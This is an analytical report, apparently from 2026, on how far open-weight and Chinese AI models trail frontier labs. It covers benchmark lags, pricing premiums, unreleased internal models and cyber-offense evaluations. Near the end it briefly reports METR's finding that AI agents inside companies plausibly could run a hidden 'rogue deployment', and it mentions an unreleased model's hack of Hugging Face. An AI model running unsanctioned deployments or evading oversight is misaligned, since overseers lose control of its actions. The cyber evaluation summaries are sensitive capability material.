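| FrontierMath | Backward | More than 7 months | scaling01 |
| Moonshot reaching Claude Mythos Preview's estimated ECI | Catch-up, forecast | 8.6 months (7.1–10.6) | scaling01 |
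| Any Chinese model reaching that ECI | Catch-up, forecast | 11 months (8.7–14.4) | scaling01 |

In July, some people said Kimi K3 was two or three months behind and others said most of a year, and this table has figures that match both claims. The short figures come from indices that favour office and coding tasks, and they measure the age of the closed model a customer would have to choose to get similar work done. For general ability, four and a half to five months is a better estimate. That estimate is based on a preliminary ECI score of 155.53. Epoch's September score was higher, at 157.33, which favours the short end of the range.

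Everyday use also suggests that benchmark scores overstated Kimi K3's ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks. They and their co-workers at the research firm SemiAnalysis still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

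The catch-up forecasts look too long in hindsight. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, so it had also passed the older Claude Fable 5. Moonshot therefore took at most 148 days to catch up with Claude Fable 5. By scaling01's estimate, Claude Mythos Preview was about as strong as Claude Fable 5. If so, Moonshot reached Claude Mythos Preview's level within seven months of that model's announcement in April. That is at the very start of the range scaling01 had forecast for Moonshot, and well before the 11 months on the overall Chinese trend. However, the forecast was for the ECI, where Kimi K3 had looked weaker than on Artificial Analysis's scales, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may look weaker there too.

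### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim about the trend, concluding that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into early, reasoning and agentic eras, and use different benchmarks for each because developers eventually master the old ones. Within each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it.

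In the early era, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to beat the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, in July 2024. The lag was about 20 months, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

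This comparison covers only three eras, and the result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. GPT-4o, another closed model from the early era, came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched it on the same benchmarks about seven and a half months later, in December. Starting from GPT-4o, the lags would be 7.5 months, 8.5 months and then five or six months, which is a modest decrease and far from a halving.

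The choice of starting date also changes the apparent trend in other records. The widest gap that yaroslavvb found on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the gap has shrunk since. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest a month later, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and has grown since. These results can both be right because DeepSeek-R1 closed much of the gap at once, so the trend is downward if measured from December 2024 but upward if measured from January 2025. Raschka's release-day lags of 71, 130, 95 and 64 days show no steady trend.

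Forecasts of when the gap will disappear are just as unreliable. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but never do on the ECI. According to Mozilla, open-weight models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its prediction on lags on an Artificial Analysis index, but by Raschka's count the best open-weight model was three months behind on that date.

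### Cyber ability

Lags in hacking skill matter more for misuse than lags in general ability. The developer of a closed model can watch for attacks, block users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and run an unmonitored copy, and the developer cannot undo the release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, therefore treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without restrictions.

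In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience, and gave each model five attempts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

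The seven-month figure comes from a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer exercises of this kind than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than lacking the hacking skill for the next step.

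AISI's earlier tests found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, so by its measurements the gap has narrowed. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It rated the model as similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in overall ability.

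All of these figures are backward lags, while preparation time is a catch-up time. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. After a jump like that, the leader's earlier scores are not a reliable basis for estimating how long followers will need to catch up.

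UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks, with partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The leading US models took full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did.

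On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. This suggests that Kimi K3 could sometimes attack a small, poorly defended company by itself. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the result does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

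These are score gaps, and the institutes did not convert them into months. They describe the assessment as preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider uncertainty interval than the estimates for other models. They switched off the US models' safeguards to measure full ability. Ordinary attackers face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal, the practical advantage of closed models is therefore smaller than the gap between the scores of 76 and 32.

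*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) uses a version of the ECI built to measure cyber ability. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. This is the best single estimate for early autumn, but it predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag may have changed since.

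A model can also be dangerous while it is well behind the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which is six or seven months behind, could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

In 2026, open-weight models and Chinese developers have lagged the frontier by nearly the same amount, because the best open-weight models have been Chinese and the best Chinese models have been open-weight. In Epoch AI's May data, for example, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.08, slightly less than the open-weight GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released a week later. The two lags could diverge if a closed model became the best Chinese model or a developer outside China released the best open-weight model.

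Since the release of Llama 3.1 in the summer of 2024, Chinese open-weight models have lagged about as far behind as open-weight models overall, according to the comparison of public and private benchmarks. Before that, the Chinese models' lag was notably longer. None of the four open-weight models that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists as important for 2023 was Chinese; two came from Meta and two from the French company Mistral. All four on its list for 2026 are Chinese.

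American companies still publish weights, but for weaker models. Amazon released Ergo, the best US open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. It scored 323 on the Progress Index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. On 3 December, Raschka estimated that Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The open-weight lag and China's lag would diverge if Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but the open-weight lag would grow by a day every day until someone else published the weights of a better model. China's lag would not change. A government worried about what criminals can download should therefore watch the open-weight lag, while one worried about a rival state needs to include closed Chinese models. The dates can differ even for a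 single model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so for up to 11 days China had a model that the rest of the world could use but not download.

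## What do prices say about a lead?

In 2023 and 2024, rivals took between five weeks and a year to match a leading model's scores at a lower price. Prices therefore suggest, as capability scores do, that most leads are worth something for months rather than years. Prices are a worse guide to who is ahead, because a company can keep its prices high after rivals catch up, or cut them while it still leads.

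Buyers will pay extra for a model that does a job better, up to what the better work is worth to them. The size of this premium shows how much they value the lead. An index cannot show this, because two extra points may matter a great deal to a software company and not at all to someone drafting emails. The lead can earn a premium until a rival offers the same ability for less. The leader then has to cut its price, improve its model or lose the buyers who care only about ability and price.

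### The best model and a fixed level of ability

The price of the best model at any given time is easy to confuse with the price of a fixed level of ability, whichever model provides it.

The best models cost about as much in 2026 as in 2023. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic both had a top list price of $40 in November 2026. Meanwhile, GPT-4's level of ability has become much cheaper. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored much higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond at about a three-hundredth of the price.

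In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The cost of running the frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

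### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how quickly the price of matching past record scores fell on six benchmarks. For each score, it found the cheapest model that matched it at each date and fitted a constant yearly rate of decline. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The table gives the rates implied by Epoch's fitted prices.

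| Benchmark | Slowest yearly fall | Fastest yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9× (GPT-3.5 Turbo's level) | 36× (GPT-4 Turbo's level) |
| HumanEval (coding) | 9× (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 37× (GPT-4) |
| Chatbot Arena (votes) | 9× (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | about 250× (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| MATH-500 | 18× (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | about 700× (GPT-4o) |
| MATH level 5 | 73× (GPT-4) | about 700× (GPT-4o) |
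| GPQA Diamond (science) | about 40× (GPT-4) | about 900× (GPT-4o) |

The highest rates come from very short periods. The 900-fold annual figure rests on four models released within seven months, over which the price fell about 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. Nobody has seen a 900-fold fall over a full year. Epoch also left out reasoning models, which produce so many tokens that their price per token is misleading. Epoch AI's later article, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), estimates a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year and describes the 2025 figures, in a footnote, as less than ideal evidence.

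The latest update, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), measures the cost per question, including the tokens spent on reasoning. It estimates that this cost falls 13-fold a year on average, with falls of 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, dropping by 66% a quarter and halving in about two months. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter and takes more than five months to halve.

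Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, which carry little markup because any hosting company can sell them. Closed models' prices fell only slightly faster than open-weight models' prices, so shrinking margins may explain part of the decline, but more efficient models probably explain most of it.

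A price can also fall sharply without a rival's involvement. In Roodman and Bye's main example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in under 18 months, and both models were OpenAI's. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that cheap open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of ability. The 13-fold rate is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a lead loses its value.

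### How long four premiums lasted

A more direct measure is the time between a leading model's launch and the launch of the first cheaper model from another company that scores at least as high. The next table uses Epoch's price data, which average input and output prices at a ratio of three to one. GPT-4's price is therefore (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens.

| Leading model | Launch | Price | First cheaper rival on GPQA Diamond | First cheaper rival on Chatbot Arena |
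|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | $37.50 | Mistral Large, $6.00, after 349 days | Claude 3 Sonnet, $6.00, after 356 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | $15.00 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.00, after 227 days | Gemini 1.5 Pro, $2.19, after 199 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | $7.50 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.00, after 38 days | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September version), $2.19, after 134 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | $6.00 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September version), $2.19, after 96 days | Never first |

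The $2.19 price for Gemini 1.5 Pro reflects a cut Google made in October 2024. The model cost more in May, though still less than GPT-4 Turbo.

The evidence that GPT-4's premium lasted a year is stronger on Arena than on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 scored 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, also scored 33%, but Epoch's price for it dates from August 2024, so it enters the data too late to count. GPT-4o's premium lasted either five weeks or more than four months, depending on the test. Premiums became shorter after GPT-4, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

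OpenAI cut prices without waiting for rivals to catch up. It launched GPT-4 Turbo, a better model at 40% of GPT-4's price, 237 days after GPT-4, when no cheaper rival had matched GPT-4 on Arena. It then launched GPT-4o at half of GPT-4 Turbo's price, ten days before Gemini 1.5 Pro matched GPT-4 Turbo on Arena. OpenAI may have expected the competition, or it may have had a model that cost less to run and wanted more customers.

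Anthropic did the opposite with Claude 3 Opus, its leading model of early 2024, which cost $30, twice as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch's data list later price changes as new entries and contain none for Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic apparently did not change the price after losing first place.

Reasoning models began with a larger premium. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) treats such premiums as a temporary reward for innovation and gives prices per million tokens of $15 for OpenAI's o1 and $0.55 for DeepSeek-R1, a 27-fold difference. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after o1-preview. Its scores were close to o1's but not equal on every test, so customers may have paid some of the premium for better performance.

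The premium for a more capable model also appears to have shrunk across the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the 13 months to February 2025, and 1.9 times as much in the 13 months to July 2026. A method that allows for error in the capability scores gives a smaller fall, from 2.2 to 1.6 times. These figures cover all the models on sale, so they measure the general premium for capability, not any one company's lead.

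Zhu finds a much slower fall in prices than Roodman and Bye do. At constant capability, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%, and did not fall in the last six months of that period. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks the typical price across the market. A few sellers can therefore offer a low price long before most others respond to it.

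### Two cases from 2026

Kimi K3 should have severely tested Anthropic's prices, because at its launch it beat Claude Opus 4.8, then at most seven weeks old, on most of the benchmarks Moonshot chose. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that open models of similar ability "at a fraction of the cost" would destroy the leading companies' margins. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) quotes a UBS strategist raising the same question about Chinese models.

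Anthropic's revenue still kept growing. Cloutier and colleagues put it at more than $65 billion a year in August, and Parekh puts it at $81 billion in November. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips did not fall after the release of either DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, open models gained share after DeepSeek-R1, but use of closed models also grew.

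So any premium based on Claude Opus 4.8's benchmark scores was justified for seven weeks at most, yet customers kept paying Anthropic. One reason is that Claude Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model after Claude Fable 5 came out in June. The whole market was also growing fast enough to hide lost sales, so Anthropic might have earned even more without Kimi K3.

According to Parekh, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models in November were tied at about 174 on the ECI and had the same top price, $40 per million tokens, as the simple reasoning predicts when neither company is ahead. But the cost per task can differ even when list prices are equal. At $40 per million tokens, the roughly 27,000 tokens GPT-6 Astra used per task in September would cost $1.08, and the 78,000 Claude Fable 5.1 used would cost $3.12. Buyers who willingly paid the higher amount would be paying a premium that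 doesn't appear in the list price.

### Why price and revenue can mislead

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost $75 per million input tokens, five times as much as o1, yet it never led the ECI. It was a very large model and expensive to run. A chip shortage can also keep prices high, since a company whose data centres are full gains little from attracting more customers. Subsidies can lower prices, since a company with patient investors can sell below cost to win users. Zhu's data also leave out private discounts to large customers, so the prices businesses pay may have fallen faster than list prices.

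Customers' habits protect a company that has lost its lead. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of business teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a company they already used. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Cheaper models are often weaker, so this comparison probably understates how many buyers would switch to a cheaper model of equal quality.

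Revenue is an even worse guide than price to who leads in general capability. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27%, although it led the ECI for most of that time. Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40%, with its biggest gain in 2025, when it never led the index. Cloutier and colleagues credit much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's revenue is therefore better evidence of a lead in one valuable product than in general capability.

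### Paying for safety work

Delaying a release is expensive when a developer can charge a premium for only a short time. If eight weeks of safety testing had delayed each finished model but not its cheaper rival, GPT-4 would have lost about 16% of its time without a cheaper equal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58%. GPT-4o would have lost 42% if models are compared by Arena votes, and all of it if they are compared by GPQA Diamond. The share of income lost would be smaller, because some customers keep paying out of habit after a rival catches up.

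The largest companies can probably afford safety staff. In May 2026, Anthropic had revenue of roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so even a highly paid safety researcher costs little relative to revenue. Computing power is harder to spare. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Safety tests use chips that a company could otherwise use to serve paying customers or develop its next model, which it needs soon if its premium is about to expire.

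Open-weight developers have less room to charge high prices, because any hosting company can sell access to their models and push down the price. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight companies would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year. If so, the developers least able to pay for long safety tests would also be unable to withdraw a model after release.

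## Do public models show who is really ahead?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. In the June data of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the model scored 5.0 points higher than the best public Anthropic model then available, a lead of a little over four months of progress. But sixteen days before that release, Anthropic had announced a better model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a small group of partners and which the index did not cover. Estimates from published test results put Mythos Preview within about a point of GPT-5.5 Pro, or roughly a month of progress.

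The difference matters because a pause in training, or a rule on how a developer must guard its models, applies to the developer's internal models. Models can also do harm before they are released. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

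### From the end of training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates several of the steps. After pretraining, Anthropic trained the model further to act as an assistant and tested successive versions. Early signs of unusual ability worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Outside groups, including METR and Epoch AI, tested the model before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The partners, which maintain important software, could use it only for cybersecurity.

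Anthropic never released Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. On 9 June, it released a newer model of the same class in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. The public therefore got a model of this class 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. Epoch AI's count of leading models starts only at the public release.

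Some earlier waits were longer. Buck, who writes for the AI safety group Redwood Research, says in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. He thinks competition has since shortened these waits, but he expects a company that is confident of a solid lead to feel less pressure to release its models. If he is right, public rankings will be least reliable when one company is far ahead.

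When a lead is measured by release dates, the error is the difference between how long the two developers held their models before release. Counting GPT-4 from the end of pretraining would add seven months to its 352 days in first place, but Claude 3 Opus, which ended that lead, also spent some time inside Anthropic before its release, and that time would have to be subtracted.

### An illustration: five months against one

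Suppose that two imaginary developers, A and B, both improve steadily at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, as estimated by Epoch AI. A holds each finished model back for five months and B for one month. The index then compares what A had five months ago with what B had one month ago, so

A's measured lead = A's true lead − (5 − 1) months

Four months at this pace is 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points.

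| True position | What the index shows |
|---|---|
| A and B are level | B ahead by 4 months (4.7 points) |
| A is ahead by 2 months (2.3 points) | B ahead by 2 months (2.3 points) |
| A is ahead by 4 months (4.7 points) | A and B level |
| A is ahead by 7 months (8.2 points) | A ahead by 3 months (3.5 points) |

The index ranks the wrong developer first whenever A's true lead is shorter than four months. If A cut its release delay to one month, it would release four months' worth of finished work at once, and its score would jump by 4.7 points even though its best model had not improved.

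The delay would also hide a pause in training from anyone watching only the index. If A stopped training today, its public scores would keep rising for five months as it released models it had already finished.

Developers release models at irregular intervals and hold them back for different lengths of time, so nobody can correct a ranking based on public models by subtracting a fixed number of months.

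### What the Mythos delay did to the record

Epoch AI's June data include an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but no score for it. *How good is Mythos?* estimated a score of 160.35 by applying Epoch's public code to the results Anthropic had reported on benchmarks that Epoch uses. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5. The best public model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.91.

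If the index had included Claude Mythos Preview from the day it was announced, Anthropic would have taken first place on 7 April, 63 days earlier than it did. OpenAI's lead before that would have lasted 117 days instead of 180. OpenAI would then have retaken first place with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April under the lower estimate, but not under the higher one.

Making this correction for Anthropic alone would be unfair. *How good is Mythos?* points out that OpenAI presented o3's results months before releasing it, and that selected companies often get models weeks before everyone else. A fair record would date every model from the same stage, but developers would have to publish dates they usually keep private.

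The choice of comparison also explains why Claude Mythos Preview looked like such a leap. Anthropic scored it on an in-house version of the ECI built mostly from private benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* reports that on this version it was five to seven months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models, but only one or two months ahead of the trend for all companies' models. *Claude Mythos #3* describes a similar analysis by Ramez Naam, in which Claude models went from well below OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, though Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the analysis is meaningful. The most likely reading is that the two companies were close to level in April, even though the public index showed OpenAI well in front. This is provisional, because OpenAI may also have had a better model that it had not released.

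Anthropic's lead in one dangerous skill was probably larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The trend would have reached GPT-5.5's score in late July and Claude Mythos Preview's in early November, which puts the two models about three and a half months apart.

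*How good is Mythos?* had found almost no such lead a month earlier, with Claude Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Epoch's estimate is better because some of the early tests used a weaker, earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, and on others both models scored too close to the maximum to tell them apart. Epoch could include newer, harder tests, on which the gap was large.

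The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they may have searched much harder. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

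### Both leaders hold models back

By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger models than the ones they were selling. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an internal model for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic called it Model 2 and had no plans to release it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.

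Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI was delaying its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

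Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.5 Pro was its developer's best model by 1 September, so their 0.77-point gap on the ECI is very weak evidence about which company was ahead.

Companies also hold models back for reasons other than safety, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions cynics' explanations, including a wish to rein in spending and a shortage of computing power.

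In the autumn, results in mathematics showed the public some of what unreleased models could do. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for proofs that a computer can check, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

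Mills then reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen sources and fits the mathematical results, so the gap between public and unreleased models is very probably real and large. But Mills gives no scores and doesn't estimate the gap in months, and the two companies' mathematical results concern different problems, so this evidence doesn't show which company is ahead. If both companies' unreleased models are equally far ahead of their public ones, the public ranking may still be correct.

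Part of the advantage inside these companies comes from computing power rather than better models. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, about ten times what the most generous $200-a-month consumer plan allows in that time. The run would have cost roughly $1,250 at the top public list price, so a determined customer could afford to give a public model the same budget and might close some of the gap.

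### The lead over open-weight models

Leading developers' unreleased models usually make their lead over open-weight developers longer than it looks. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of a four-month lag may be too short.

The size of the error depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Fable 5 within 148 days of that model's release. If Claude Mythos Preview was about as strong as Fable 5, the lag is 211 days from Mythos Preview's announcement and 253 days from the day Anthropic's staff first used it. The 253-day figure somewhat overstates the true lead, because the version staff first used in February was weaker and Moonshot must also have had its own model for a while before releasing it.

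The 211-day figure is the most useful of these for cyber defence. Anthropic's partners could start looking for flaws on 7 April, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with similar general ability, became free to download on 4 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weaker at hacking, in which case defenders have had longer than 211 days.

### Who can see inside?

Working at one of these companies is not enough to know who leads. Buck guesses that being an insider is about as useful as knowing what well-connected outsiders will know in two and a half months. But most of what insiders know is about their own employer, and they hear about rivals largely through rumour. A chief executive deciding whether there is time for a delay therefore has to guess how far along rivals are, despite knowing their own company's progress well.

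Governments sometimes learn more than the public does. According to Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026), Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model by 29 March, nine days before the model was announced. Buck notes that a California law also makes companies report to the state's emergency office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

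The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use, and found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). This is solid evidence about a non-public model, but it covers only hacking, and only a model that Anthropic had chosen to announce.

METR has had the broadest view of the companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable ones between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. METR set out to assess that danger, not to rank the companies. Its *Our current approach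 to assessing risks of loss of control* records a second exercise, held from August to October. Between the two exercises, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that took first place on the public index.

Even full access to a model does not guarantee a precise measure of its capabilities. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's score had a wide margin of error. In August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement.

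An evaluator with access to several companies' best models could still run the same new, hard tests on each and publish only how many months apart they are. A company considering a delay would then know how much time it had, and no company would have to reveal how it trains its models. But a company that learned it was just behind might speed up its work in response.

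## What makes a lead last or fade?

In a 2023 pitch deck, quoted by TechCrunch that April, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far the forecast looks wrong.

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). But in early December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind on one index, and Moonshot, the company that trains it, was founded only in 2023. Google DeepMind, which had the world's best model for part of late 2025, had fallen well behind by summer 2026.

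A narrower version of the forecast may still come true, in which a small group of companies pulls away together. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the index since 2023. The cycles after 2026 have also barely begun.

Anthropic expected its next frontier model to need around 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which was enormous at the time. By one rough estimate, OpenAI later used about 400 times as much to train GPT-4.5. Anthropic correctly predicted that models would become much bigger, but its rivals also built bigger models.

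### How much does compute explain?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of training compute from the effect of better techniques. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

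ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the right-hand side, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect covers improvements that reach the whole field. The developer effect covers whatever one company does better than small developers across all its models, and the model effect is what remains.

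Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same score as one in the later period. The developer effects range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia, compared with small developers.

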